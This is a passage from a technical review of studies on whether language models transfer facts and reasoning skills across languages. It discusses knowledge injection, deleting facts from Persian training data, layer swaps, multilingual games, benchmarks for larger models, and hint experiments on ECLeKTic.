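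Transfer involving Japanese and Mandarin was weaker than among English, French and Spanish for every model. It was also often worse from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker scores to linguistic distance, but the three European languages share an alphabet as well as a family, so the results can't separate the effect of distance from that of script. Indonesian, which shares only the alphabet, did well in Goldman and colleagues' tests, so script may be the more important factor. Translation quality may also contribute, since human raters gave the Japanese training documents 3.9 out of 5 for fluency and the French ones 4.5, although both scored close to 5 for accuracy.

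Within each model family, larger models transferred better, but the gains shrank with size. All six models in the main comparison are small and open, and none of these injection tests covers the strongest models of 2026.

### Facts removed from Persian text

Deleting facts lets researchers study knowledge that a model gained in ordinary pre-training. Oji and colleagues took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code and trained it further on about 55 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some of the original data so that the model would forget less English. Their test has 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. For each one, the model has to rank the true sentence above four similar false ones that name other places.

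The difficulty lies in removing a fact completely. For every fact, the researchers listed the forms in which the subject's name might appear, such as "Picasso" as well as "Pablo Picasso", together with Persian spelling variants. They also left out some very common subjects. Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have taken about 6% of the Persian text with them. The researchers then compared several versions of the Persian data:

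| Persian training data | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy on facts correct in English | Accuracy on facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| All sentences | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

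Deleting only the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer, such as "Einstein" and "Princeton", can leave the fact in the training data, because a page can mention Einstein in one sentence and his death in Princeton in the next. After this deletion, the model still correctly answered in Persian 30.1% of the questions it got wrong in English, and these answers are unlikely to have come from English. When the researchers deleted every sentence that named the subject, the figure dropped to 24.4%, almost the same as for the model without Persian training.

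That model's 26.0% is the empirical baseline, so a score a few points above the 20% expected from guessing isn't evidence that Persian training gave a model access to English facts.

The transfer score after full deletion was 39.9%, but this includes facts the model would have got right without any transfer. If this happened as often as it did for the facts the model got wrong in English (24.4%), only about a fifth of the facts it answered correctly in English transferred.

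A fact that is easy in English may also be easy in Persian, for example because the false answers are implausible. This alone could make a model do better in Persian on the facts it got right in English than on those it got wrong. Oji and colleagues therefore looked for the same gap in the English model, arguing that it should also appear there if easy questions were the whole explanation. The gap was only 3.4 points in the English model, compared with 15.5 after Persian training, which leaves about 12 points attributable to transfer.

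The comparison isn't fully convincing, because the English model can hardly read Persian, and a question may be easy only for a model that understands it. A better control would be a model trained only on the reduced Persian text. The researchers trained a Persian-only model, but on the full text. It scored 35.0%, while the model that had learned English first scored 46.6% on the same Persian data. The extra 11.6 points could reflect transferred facts, but also better general language ability from the longer training.

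The transfer score rose from 39.9% to 49.9% when the researchers picked each question's wrong answers at random from the answers to other questions. A model can then do well by linking a Persian name with an Iranian city, without knowing where the person was born.

Facts about subjects that were frequent in the English data transferred more often. Subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in English had transfer scores near the floor, while those mentioned between 100,000 and 10 million times scored 46% to 51%. Even among subjects with more than a million mentions, the model trained on the full Persian text scored far higher, at 82%.

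Oji and colleagues also report a transfer score of 41.5% for general facts and 25.0% for facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world. The second score is based on a small sample, because the model answered only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related questions correctly in English. It answered about six of those 24 correctly in Persian.

Replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the subject's name made the model perform worse. The researchers suggest that repeating the name may have given the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of the subject. But the result reversed when they phrased the test as questions and answers, so it's unclear whether repeating a name helps or hinders transfer.

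### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model instead of adding a new one. An experimenter could edit a model so that it names a different city as Einstein's place of death when asked in English, then ask the same question in Persian. Guo and colleagues mention two benchmarks, MLaKE and BMIKE-53, that test whether these edits carry over to other languages.

If editing a fact in English also changes the Persian answer, the two languages probably share some of the information or the process that produces the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have a separate Persian copy of the fact, or the edit may have affected only the English wording. Editing tests something slightly different from injection because the model may have learned the original fact in both languages. What an edit tests also depends on the method. BMIKE-53 studies editing through in-context learning,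 with the new fact in the prompt, so it tests contextual knowledge.

### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pre-training

The main objection to knowledge injection is that a model may store facts learned during brief fine-tuning differently from facts learned in many contexts during pre-training. If so, a failure to transfer injected facts might be only weak evidence about whether pre-trained facts transfer. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* acknowledges that adding the facts another way could give different results.

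Some evidence suggests that the teaching method matters. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training a model to memorise facts first, then training it on English prompts about some of them. Models trained this way could apply what they had learned to other memorised facts, including in other languages, and generalised better than after a single stage of training. More varied prompts also helped. However, Gao and colleagues found little overall improvement when they updated all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Their fine-tuning technique is therefore a less likely cause of CLiKA's low scores, but the objection to fine-tuning in general remains.

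A more direct reply is to insert the invented facts during pre-training. *PreAlign* (2024) describes tests that did this at successive points in a model's training. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used a much more detailed design. They created 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and scattered documents about them through the pre-training text of two-language models. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. For each pair of languages $A$ and $B$, they then fitted

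$$a = c + u\,n_A + v\,n_B + e,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy on a fact in language $A$, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of times it met the fact in each language. The constant $c$ is the accuracy without any exposure, and $e$ is the error. The ratio $v/u$ shows how much one exposure in the other language is worth compared with one in the language of the test.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9% over both directions in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% in the smaller model. Training the smaller English–Arabic model on a fact 100 times in one language thus helped about as much as training it on the fact once in the other.

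The measure can detect transfer when it occurs. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, so nothing built into the models identified a word as the same in both copies. The ratio was about zero. When they made matching tokens share half of their learned representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

These percentages measure something different from the transfer scores of other studies, so their small size doesn't necessarily contradict those scores. At a ratio of 5.9%, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a fact 1,000 times in English is equivalent to training it on that fact about 59 times in Arabic, which might be enough for it to answer some Arabic questions correctly. This would also fit Oji and colleagues' finding that frequent subjects transfer better. The conversion is rough because the formula assumes that accuracy rises linearly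 with repetition, whereas it rises quickly over the first few repetitions and then levels off.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, also avoided fine-tuning by training very small models (about 2 million parameters) from scratch on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The two "languages" were separate sets of sentence patterns, with names, cities and years spelled the same in both. The models recalled over 99% of the facts in the language in which they had learned them, but between 40% and 100% in the other. So facts may not transfer even when a model has learned them almost perfectly and from the start of its training.

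Blum and colleagues found that transfer was better when more of the facts appeared in both languages, and worse when the language itself was a clue to the answer, as when a city appeared much more often in one language than in the other. They showed the effect of this imbalance by adding the same number of new facts to the training data in two ways. Transfer improved when the additions made each city and year equally common in both languages, and was worst when they increased the imbalance. Making the languages harder to tell apart also helped, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

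These models are far simpler than any real language model, but the results suggest another reason for caution about CLiKA and CLKT_X. In both benchmarks, the model is trained on half of the facts in both languages. These examples are meant to show the model how to answer in the target language, but they may also teach it to connect the two languages. A model that learned every fact only in English might transfer fewer of them.

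The pre-training experiments and the Persian deletions make it unlikely that fine-tuning alone explains weak transfer. But they don't show that facts learned in fine-tuning transfer at the same rate as facts learned in pre-training, and no study here adds the same facts to the same model both ways. Knowledge injection is therefore more useful for comparing models or languages under one procedure than for estimating how much of a model's existing English knowledge is available in Japanese.

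## Separating reasoning skill from factual recall in one task

Knowledge injection tests only recall, but many questions also require an inference. To decide whether more people alive today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, a model must recall facts about both men's descendants and then compare them. A model that answers correctly in English but not in Polish may have failed at either step, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which.

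### Putting the facts in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated recall from reasoning by varying how many supporting facts they gave the model. They used StrategyQA, the source of the Genghis Khan question, which pairs yes-or-no questions with facts from Wikipedia, such as how many children each man had. Each prompt included none of these facts, one, two or all of them. The fewer facts a prompt included, the more the model had to recall.

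They fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA 2 Chat, BLOOMZ, Mistral and Qwen 1.5) on 2,061 English questions, then tested them on 228 others in English and nine more languages: German, French, Italian, Russian, Polish, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese. In every language, all four models transferred better with the facts than without them. LLaMA 2 also transferred better the more facts it received. The pattern was the same on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions with two supporting facts each.

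Their measure is the transfer score with a correction for guessing:

$$\text{XLTR}(s,t) = \frac{\dfrac{|C_s \cap C_t|}{|C_s|} - A_r}{1 - A_r},$$

where $C_s$ and $C_t$ are the sets of questions the model answers correctly in the source and target languages, and $A_r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions correctly in English, and 70 of those also in French. Its ratio is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. One would expect this ratio if the model could work out 60 of the answers in French and guessed the other 40, getting 10 right. On yes-or-no questions, the same 70% would give a ratio of only 0.40. CLiKA's score is not divided by $1 - A_r$, so its maximum is 0.95 instead of 1.

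The correction accounts for lucky guesses in the target language but not in the source language, which matters when comparing prompts with and without facts. Suppose a model given the facts can work out 80% of the yes-or-no answers in English and guesses the rest, scoring 90%. If it can also work out those answers in the target language, and its guesses in the two languages are unrelated, its ratio is 0.89. Without the facts, suppose it knows only 30% of the answers and scores 65%. Its ratio drops to 0.46, although everything it knows still transfers. Some of the drop that Hu and colleagues found may therefore come from more guessing in English. Counting only questions that a model answers correctly in English on repeated attempts would reduce this problem.

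### Reasoning with nothing to recall

A StrategyQA question can require recall even when the prompt contains all its supporting facts. For example, one question is whether you are likely to find a crucifix in Karachi. The supporting facts are that the crucifix is a Christian symbol and that Pakistan is mostly Muslim, so the model still has to recall that Karachi is in Pakistan.

Translation can also create such gaps. One English arithmetic problem gives the numbers of tree frogs, poison frogs and wood frogs, and the solver has to find the total number of frogs. In French, tree frogs are "rainettes" while the other two are kinds of "grenouilles", so a model has to know that a rainette is a frog.

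Hu and colleagues therefore built a set of four-option questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. GPT-4 wrote sentence templates in all ten languages, people checked them, and a program filled in the numbers, words and invented names.

| Part | Input | Rule | Correct option | English training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 11 and 645 | Add the numbers | 656 | 8,000 |
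| Symbolic | education, game, president, night, man | Swap the fifth and second words, then delete the second | education, president, night, game | 2,000 |
| Logic | Alex is Aurora Vale. Everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta. | Apply the general statement to Alex | Alex is Omicron Delta | 4,000 |

After training in English, the models often had a transfer ratio above 0.90 in seven of the nine other languages, and sometimes close to 1. This may be near the maximum. Hu and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 to answer at least 85% of the English questions correctly. If it answered exactly 85% correctly and its guesses in the two languages were unrelated on the rest, complete transfer would give a ratio of about 0.94.

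The exceptions were Arabic and Hebrew for LLaMA 2 and Mistral, and German and Hebrew for BLOOMZ. Arabic and Hebrew each made up less than 0.005% of LLaMA 2's pre-training text, so the model may have been weak in both languages. Hu and colleagues tested this explanation with models that other developers had trained further on Arabic or Hebrew. The ratio rose considerably in both languages and passed 0.95 in Hebrew. The language of the fine-tuning examples mattered much less. LLaMA 2 transferred about as well after training on Arabic or Hebrew questions as after training on German or Chinese ones.

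The models did poorly on these questions before fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues conclude that most of the models' later ability in other languages came from the English training. But a model that can already add two numbers in French may fail if it doesn't understand the question format, which gives a "transformation rule" and then requires an "output". The English examples may have mainly taught the model to handle this format. That would still be skill transfer, but of a narrower skill than arithmetic or logic.

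### Shared processing inside the model

Hu and colleagues also looked inside LLaMA 2 while it processed the same question in different languages. They compared the lists of numbers that each layer produced, and counted how many neurons (individual units of the network) were active in every language. For a question $x$, the overlap is

$$\text{NAO}(x) = \frac{|L| \cdot \left|\bigcap_{l \in L} S^l(x)\right|}{\sum_{l \in L} |S^l(x)|},$$

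where $L$ is the set of languages and $S^l(x)$ is the set of neurons active in language $l$. If 100 neurons are active in each of two languages and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 2 × 60 / 200 = 0.60.

On both measures, the languages were more alike for the constructed reasoning questions than for factual questions from MKQA and two other datasets. The difference was clearest in the middle layers. Fine-tuning on reasoning questions made the languages still more alike, while fine-tuning on factual questions made little difference or made them less alike. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that the model reasons with similar neurons in every language but stores facts in different neurons for each language.

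They acknowledge that they didn't identify particular reasoning or knowledge neurons. The two kinds of question also differ in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning. The constructed questions follow a fixed template, often contain the same digits in every language, and always have a letter from A to D as the answer. The answer to an MKQA question may be a name whose script varies between languages. Some of the similarity could come from these features.

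Moving layers from one model to another is a more direct test. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained six copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason step by step, one each in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, using roughly 500,000 examples per copy. They then replaced some middle layers of each non-English copy with the English copy's. The French copy continued to reason in French, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 72.4 to 74.7. Scores also rose in the other four languages, though by less than a point in Chinese. If the reasoning done in the middle layers were specific to one language, the swap should have lowered the scores. However, the copies started from the same model, so the result may not hold for models pre-trained separately.

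### The same model playing in two languages

The high transfer ratios might suggest that a model reasons about equally well in any language it can read. Cheng and colleagues' games suggest otherwise. They tested Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese. Two copies of a model played each other, each with its own language. For languages $A$ and $B$, the win-loss margin is

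$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{W_A - L_A}{N},$$

where $W_A$ and $L_A$ are the numbers of games that the copy using language $A$ won and lost, and $N$ is the total, including draws. If the German copy wins 250 of 800 games against the English one, loses 450 and draws 100, its margin is −0.25.

Each model played 800 matches of each game for every pairing of languages, with each language going first in half of them. There were 36 pairings, including each language with itself, so the three models played 518,400 matches across the six games. Cheng and colleagues averaged each language's margin against the other seven, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest. This gap can range from 0 to 2.

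| Game | What the players do | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Divide 20 units among three battlefields | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Nim | Take objects from piles | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Get three in a row | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak | Connect two opposite sides of a board | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or betray over ten rounds | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
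| Kuhn poker | Bet with one of three cards | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. A model's general ability didn't predict how evenly it played across languages. Gemma had the lowest average on a multilingual exam benchmark but the smallest average gap.

The gaps are less useful for comparing games. Colonel Blotto lasts up to nine rounds, which magnifies small advantages. A player with a 65% chance of winning each round would win most of nine rounds about 83% of the time. In Kuhn poker, the luck of the cards can hide differences in skill. Some losses also came from invalid actions, which made up 9.3% of Ministral's actions in Kuhn poker in English and 20.9% in Hebrew.

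In tic-tac-toe, German was Gemma's weakest language, with an average margin of −0.22. When the model read the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to +0.20, close to the +0.25 it achieved entirely in English. The change therefore recovered

$$\frac{0.20 - (-0.22)}{0.25 - (-0.22)} = 89.4\%$$

of the difference. Gemma evidently understood the German instructions well enough, and its trouble lay mostly in reasoning in German. Not every change of language helped as much, since reasoning in Spanish recovered only 17.0%. In SimpleTak, switching from German to English reasoning recovered 60.5%.

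### Nim as a test of both

Nim requires a model to recall the winning method and then carry out its calculation. All games started with piles of 3, 4 and 5, where only one of the 12 possible first moves wins. A model choosing at random would find it 8.3% of the time.

| Language | Qwen3: mentions of the method | Qwen3: winning first move | Ministral 3: mentions of the method | Ministral 3: winning first move |
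|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 150,005 | 80.8% | 538,093 | 34.6% |
| French | 159,675 | 24.6% | 812,283 | 31.3% |
| Arabic | 24,814 | 10.5% | 14,610 | 8.0% |
| Hebrew | 20,002 | 4.0% | 2,753 | 10.8% |

In Arabic and Hebrew, both models rarely mentioned the method and played the winning first move about as often as a random player would, or less often. Of Ministral's few mentions in Arabic, 70% came from the 3.7% of games in which it had switched to the Latin alphabet. In French, by contrast, Qwen mentioned the method slightly more often than in English but played the winning move less than a third as often, so it probably recalled the method but failed to apply it.

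The number of mentions is a rough measure of recall, because a model can name the method many times in one game or use it without naming it. Gemma mentioned the method three times as often in Arabic as in English, yet it played the winning first move more than 99% of the time in both. This also explains Gemma's tiny gap on Nim, because whoever goes first wins with correct play, and each language went first in half the games.

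### Why training transfers but play is uneven

Hu and colleagues trained models in a narrow skill until they were good at it in English, then measured how well the skill transferred to other languages. Their ratio counts only questions that a model answered correctly in English. Cheng and colleagues did no training, and their margins measure how evenly models use their existing skills across languages. A model could transfer nearly everything it learns from new English examples to other languages and still play games better in some languages than in others, because it has had more practice at reasoning in those languages.

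The tasks also differ in length. Hu and colleagues allowed their models to answer only with a letter, so the models wrote no reasoning in the target language. Cheng and colleagues told theirs to reason in the language of the game over many turns, where small weaknesses add up. A player with a 95% chance of making a good move each time will get through five moves without a mistake only 77% of the time.

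The studies agree on some of the weak languages. Hebrew was among the exceptions for three of the four models that Hu and colleagues tested, and among the worst languages for all three models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Both studies used small models.

In other experiments, the difficulty was in understanding the question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics problems to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which reasons mainly in English whatever the language of the question. It solved 96.5% of them in English and 29.3% in Swahili. Inserting a correct English translation of the question at the start of its reasoning raised its Swahili score to 88.0%. The model could do the mathematics but had misunderstood the Swahili. Without the translation, taking the answer from its reasoning instead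 of its final reply gave a score of only 31.7%, so writing the reply in Swahili was not the main problem.

On competition problems, the translation raised the Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the English score of 53.9%. Kang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between languages to understanding, and the part their tests don't explain to reasoning. This division applies to models that reason in English. Gemma, by contrast, struggled with German tic-tac-toe because it had to reason in German.

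Lasbordes and colleagues' results support both explanations. For each language other than English, they trained one copy of a model to reason in that language and another to reason in English about the same questions. Averaged over mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, reasoning in the other language scored 1.9 to 3.5 points lower. With enough training, a model can therefore reason almost as well in French as in English. The loss was larger on competition mathematics, however, reaching 12 points in Swahili.

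The copy trained entirely in English also shows how far a broader set of reasoning skills transfers. On questions in French, it scored 74.3, compared with 75.0 for the copy trained on French questions with English reasoning. The difference was similarly small in German and Spanish. The scores were 66.5 and 73.9 in Chinese, and 38.0 and 70.5 in Swahili. As in Hu and colleagues' experiments, English training carried over almost completely to some languages but poorly to a language the model didn't read well.

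### Evidence from larger models

Larger models have much smaller gaps on school-level reasoning. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses test questions that professional translators translated into Southeast Asian languages. The table shows accuracy in English and average accuracy across eight languages with little training text, including Khmer, Lao and Javanese.

| Model | Mathematics, English | Mathematics, eight languages | Science, English | Science, eight languages |
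|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 | 49.2 |

Qwen's English score in mathematics was only 6 points below Gemini's, but its average in the other languages was 60 points lower. *PluraMath* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more stable across languages than small models, though some gap in mathematics remained. Gemini's gap in mathematics is small partly because the test was easy for it. Out of 250 problems per language, it missed 2 in English and an average of 9 in the other eight. A harder test might separate the languages more.

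The science questions require recall as well as reasoning, yet Gemini did almost equally well on them in every group of languages. School science is probably well covered in its training data, so the result doesn't show that rarer facts would be as accessible.

A model can also score similarly across languages without reasoning in each of them. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that the large open models it examined, including DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, almost always reasoned in English, even when they replied in another language. Scores on a multilingual competition-mathematics test closely followed scores on an English one (rank correlation 0.94). Skorobogat and colleagues argue that such tests measure mathematics more than command of a language. The correlation covers only six versions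 of three models, and although it shows that models rank similarly on the two tests, it doesn't show that each model does equally well in every language.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a similar tendency in reasoning that models don't write out. The models' internal processing converged on an English-centred path, and their unwritten reasoning was weak in languages with little training text.

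Han and colleagues told models to reason in the language of the problem. Their results are therefore better evidence of reasoning in Khmer or Lao, at least if the models did no hidden reasoning in English. In a separate comparison, models generally did as well or better when told to reason in English. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice of language made almost no difference in mathematics.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) compares general questions with questions about local facts. The benchmark has over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, mostly collected from local sources. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English and sorted them by type. General questions, such as those on mathematics and physics, have the same answers everywhere. Local questions cover facts recorded mainly in the region's own sources, such as those about traditional instruments and local historical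 figures.

| Model | General questions, original language | General questions, English | Local facts, original language | Local facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

Translation into English lowered the three commercial models' scores even on general questions. These models are usually at least as good in English, so the translations probably introduced some errors. Scores fell more on local facts. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 11.9 points on local facts and 5.6 on general questions, a difference of 6.3. The difference was 6.4 for GPT-5.5 and 5.2 for Claude Opus 4.7.

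We would expect this extra loss if the models could recall some local facts only in the language they learned them in. But the name of a folk instrument is harder to translate than a physics problem, and people did not check all the translations, so GPT-5.5's translation mistakes may have caused some of the extra loss.

On 13.6% of the questions about a particular region, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. This suggests that they lacked the relevant knowledge and so had none to transfer.

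Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between English and other languages on general questions, although the average gap did shrink with size in Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse. In Gemma 3, it fell from 9.2 points with 4 billion parameters to 4.0 with 27 billion. In Apertus, it was 9.2 points with both 8 billion and 70 billion.

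### Skills and facts compared

Skills have generally transferred better than facts. One of the closest comparisons comes from LLaMA 2, which was tested in other languages after English training on both CLiKA and Hu and colleagues' reasoning questions, with scores corrected for guessing. On CLiKA's questions about invented places, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.12 in French and zero in Chinese. On the reasoning questions, the 7-billion-parameter model often scored above 0.90 in the same languages. CLiKA's translated names account for some of this difference, but facts also transferred incompletely in tests without that complication, such as CLKT_X and Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment.

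Differences in script also seem to affect factual recall more than skills. Recall was weaker across scripts in both *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* and Bajpai and colleagues' tests, while performance on school mathematics was almost unaffected.

These comparisons probably make the difference look larger than it is. Researchers can choose facts that are rare or absent in the target language, but they can't do the same with addition or simple logic, which a model may have learned separately in every major language. Testing the model before fine-tuning can reveal these skills, but it may miss them if the test format is unfamiliar. A closer match to an invented fact would be an invented procedure, such as a new way of combining two numbers, taught only in English and tested in Polish.

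## When a known fact is missed in another language: storage or access

Suppose a model gives Tobias Meister's name when asked in German who dubs Brad Pitt, but names someone else when asked in Korean. A transfer test records this failure but not its cause, which could be storage, access or expression. In a storage failure, the model keeps separate facts for each language, and its German copy plays no part in a Korean answer. In an access failure, the model has one copy that could serve every language, but the Korean question doesn't retrieve it, perhaps because the model doesn't recognise a name in Korean spelling. In an expression failure, the model retrieves the fact when asked in Korean, but gives the right name only on some attempts or writes it wrongly.

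| Test | Storage | Access | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the fact in German, then ask in Korean | The Korean answer stays the same | The change can show up in Korean | The change usually shows up in Korean |
| Add the subject's German name to the Korean question | Helps only if it leads the model to its German copy | Helps | Makes little difference |
| Ask ten times in Korean | The answers have no connection with the German one | The right answer is rare | The right answer is the most common, or appears misspelled |

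These predictions overlap. If a German name helps a model answer in Korean, the fact must be somewhere in its weights. But the name may have helped the model retrieve either a shared copy of the fact or a German-specific one.

### Adding hints to ECLeKTic's questions

Goldman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on their questions about facts recorded in only one language's Wikipedia, giving it more help at each step. The last column shows accuracy in the source language, calculated from the other two scores.

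| What the prompt contains | Overall success | Transfer score | Accuracy in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.5 | 62.3 | 55.4 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages if useful | 35.3 | 64.4 | 54.8 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| That name and the article's title in the source language | 47.4 | 75.8 | 62.5 |
| The source passage | 94.3 | 96.0 | 98.2 |

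General advice to look beyond the language of the question made almost no difference, so the model wasn't failing just because it lacked that advice.

Naming the source language in the prompt raised overall success by 6.9 points. The name of a language gives little information about most answers, so the model must have had some of the missing facts in its weights. But it does make some answers easier to guess, such as which country AFN Bremerhaven was in when the prompt mentions German. The gain is also consistent with both a storage problem and an access problem, since the word "German" could direct the model to a separate German copy of the fact.

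The title adds the original spelling of the subject's name, which should help if the model hadn't recognised it. But a title can also contain the answer. The title of the German article behind the Brad Pitt example is Tobias Meister, the name the question asks for. On questions like that, the model could succeed by copying the title.

The hints also improved recall in the source language, from about 55% to 62%. If the transfer score had stayed at 62.3%, this alone would have raised overall success to 38.9%. So about a third of the 12.9-point gain from the language name and title came from better source-language recall rather than better transfer between languages.

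The high score with the passage rules out misunderstood questions, bad translations and trouble writing the answer as major causes of failure. Because the passage supplies the facts, the score doesn't show whether the model had stored them, and it doesn't rule out unstable recall. Much of the final jump comes from facts that the model couldn't recall in any tested language pair. With the title hint, the model was still wrong in the source language on 37.5% of items, while it was right in the source language but wrong in the target language on only about 15%.

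Goldman and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is much more in retrieving knowledge across languages than in processing it. This is a good argument that the main cause is not expression, at least in the sense of being unable to write the answer, but it does not settle whether the cause is storage or access.

### Names in another script

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn studied the effect of spelling more closely in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*. They tested five open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a set of questions about local facts in 31 languages. For each dataset they fitted

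$$P(\text{correct}) = c + b_1 r + b_2 m + b_3 f + b_4 i + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the model's reading-comprehension score in the language of the question. The other three variables are 1 or 0 depending on whether the source and target languages share a script ($m$), belong to the same family ($f$), or are the same language ($i$). The remaining terms adjust for the model and the source language.

Sharing a script added 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once the formula included script, sharing a language family or the same language had no statistically significant effect. This is evidence against the idea that models store facts separately by language. If a model kept Indonesian facts apart from Spanish ones, a question about an Indonesian fact should be easier in Indonesian than in Spanish, even after allowing for reading ability. The result is still consistent with storage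 by script, and the analysis could have missed a small advantage for the source language.

The researchers then began each model's thinking with a sentence that gave the key name in its original spelling. As a control, they used the same sentence without the name. Across three models on ECLeKTic, including the name raised accuracy by about 2 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. The average gap between different-script and same-script questions narrowed from 6.5 points to 5.0. Trouble with names is therefore one cause of failed access, but it seems to explain only about a quarter of that gap in these models.

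In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect for Gemini 2.0 models. Leaving the names in a translated question in their original form recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy lost between source and target languages. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the studies used different models and measured different gaps. But both results are hard to explain if the model can't access the fact at all in the target language.

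Models can also recognise a name in a spelling they have probably never seen. One Hindi question asks which body part of a goddess fell at Pavagadh. Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet models answered the question correctly in almost every language.

Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to improve access by fine-tuning two models on a few hundred invented examples of reasoning about what the original name might have been. The examples weren't chosen to teach facts, so any improvement should come from better use of what the models had already learned. The smaller model's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, a small gain that is only weak evidence of better access. The researchers also warn that some rare names have no agreed spelling in other scripts, so even a Korean reader might not know who a question in Korean was about.

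### Thinking in the language of the fact

A model can look for a fact in another language without any hint about the name. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had models translate a question, answer it in the other language, and translate the answer back. They wrote all the instructions in the language of the question. The approach helped all six models they tested. Their detailed ECLeKTic results, which the table of scores doesn't attribute to a particular model, are as follows:

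| How the model answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly | 38.4 |
| After thinking in the language of the question | 44.6 |
| After thinking in English | 47.6 |
| After thinking in the source language, which the prompt names | 51.0 |
| After considering where the fact comes from and choosing a language | 53.1 |
| By combining 13 attempts of that last kind | 59.3 |

These figures measure accuracy on each question as asked, whether or not the model could answer it in the source language. They therefore do not separate better transfer from better recall in general.

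Thinking in the source language added 12.6 points, but thinking in the question's own language added 6.2, so about half of the gain came from thinking at all. Thinking in English also did better than thinking in the question's language, although only 39 of the 384 facts come from English Wikipedia. If each fact could be reached only through its source language, thinking in English or in the question's language should not have helped this much, though some of the facts may also have been in English training text. The 3.4-point advantage of the source language over English fits either explanation. German words, for example, might be better cues for a shared fact, or they might lead to a German copy.

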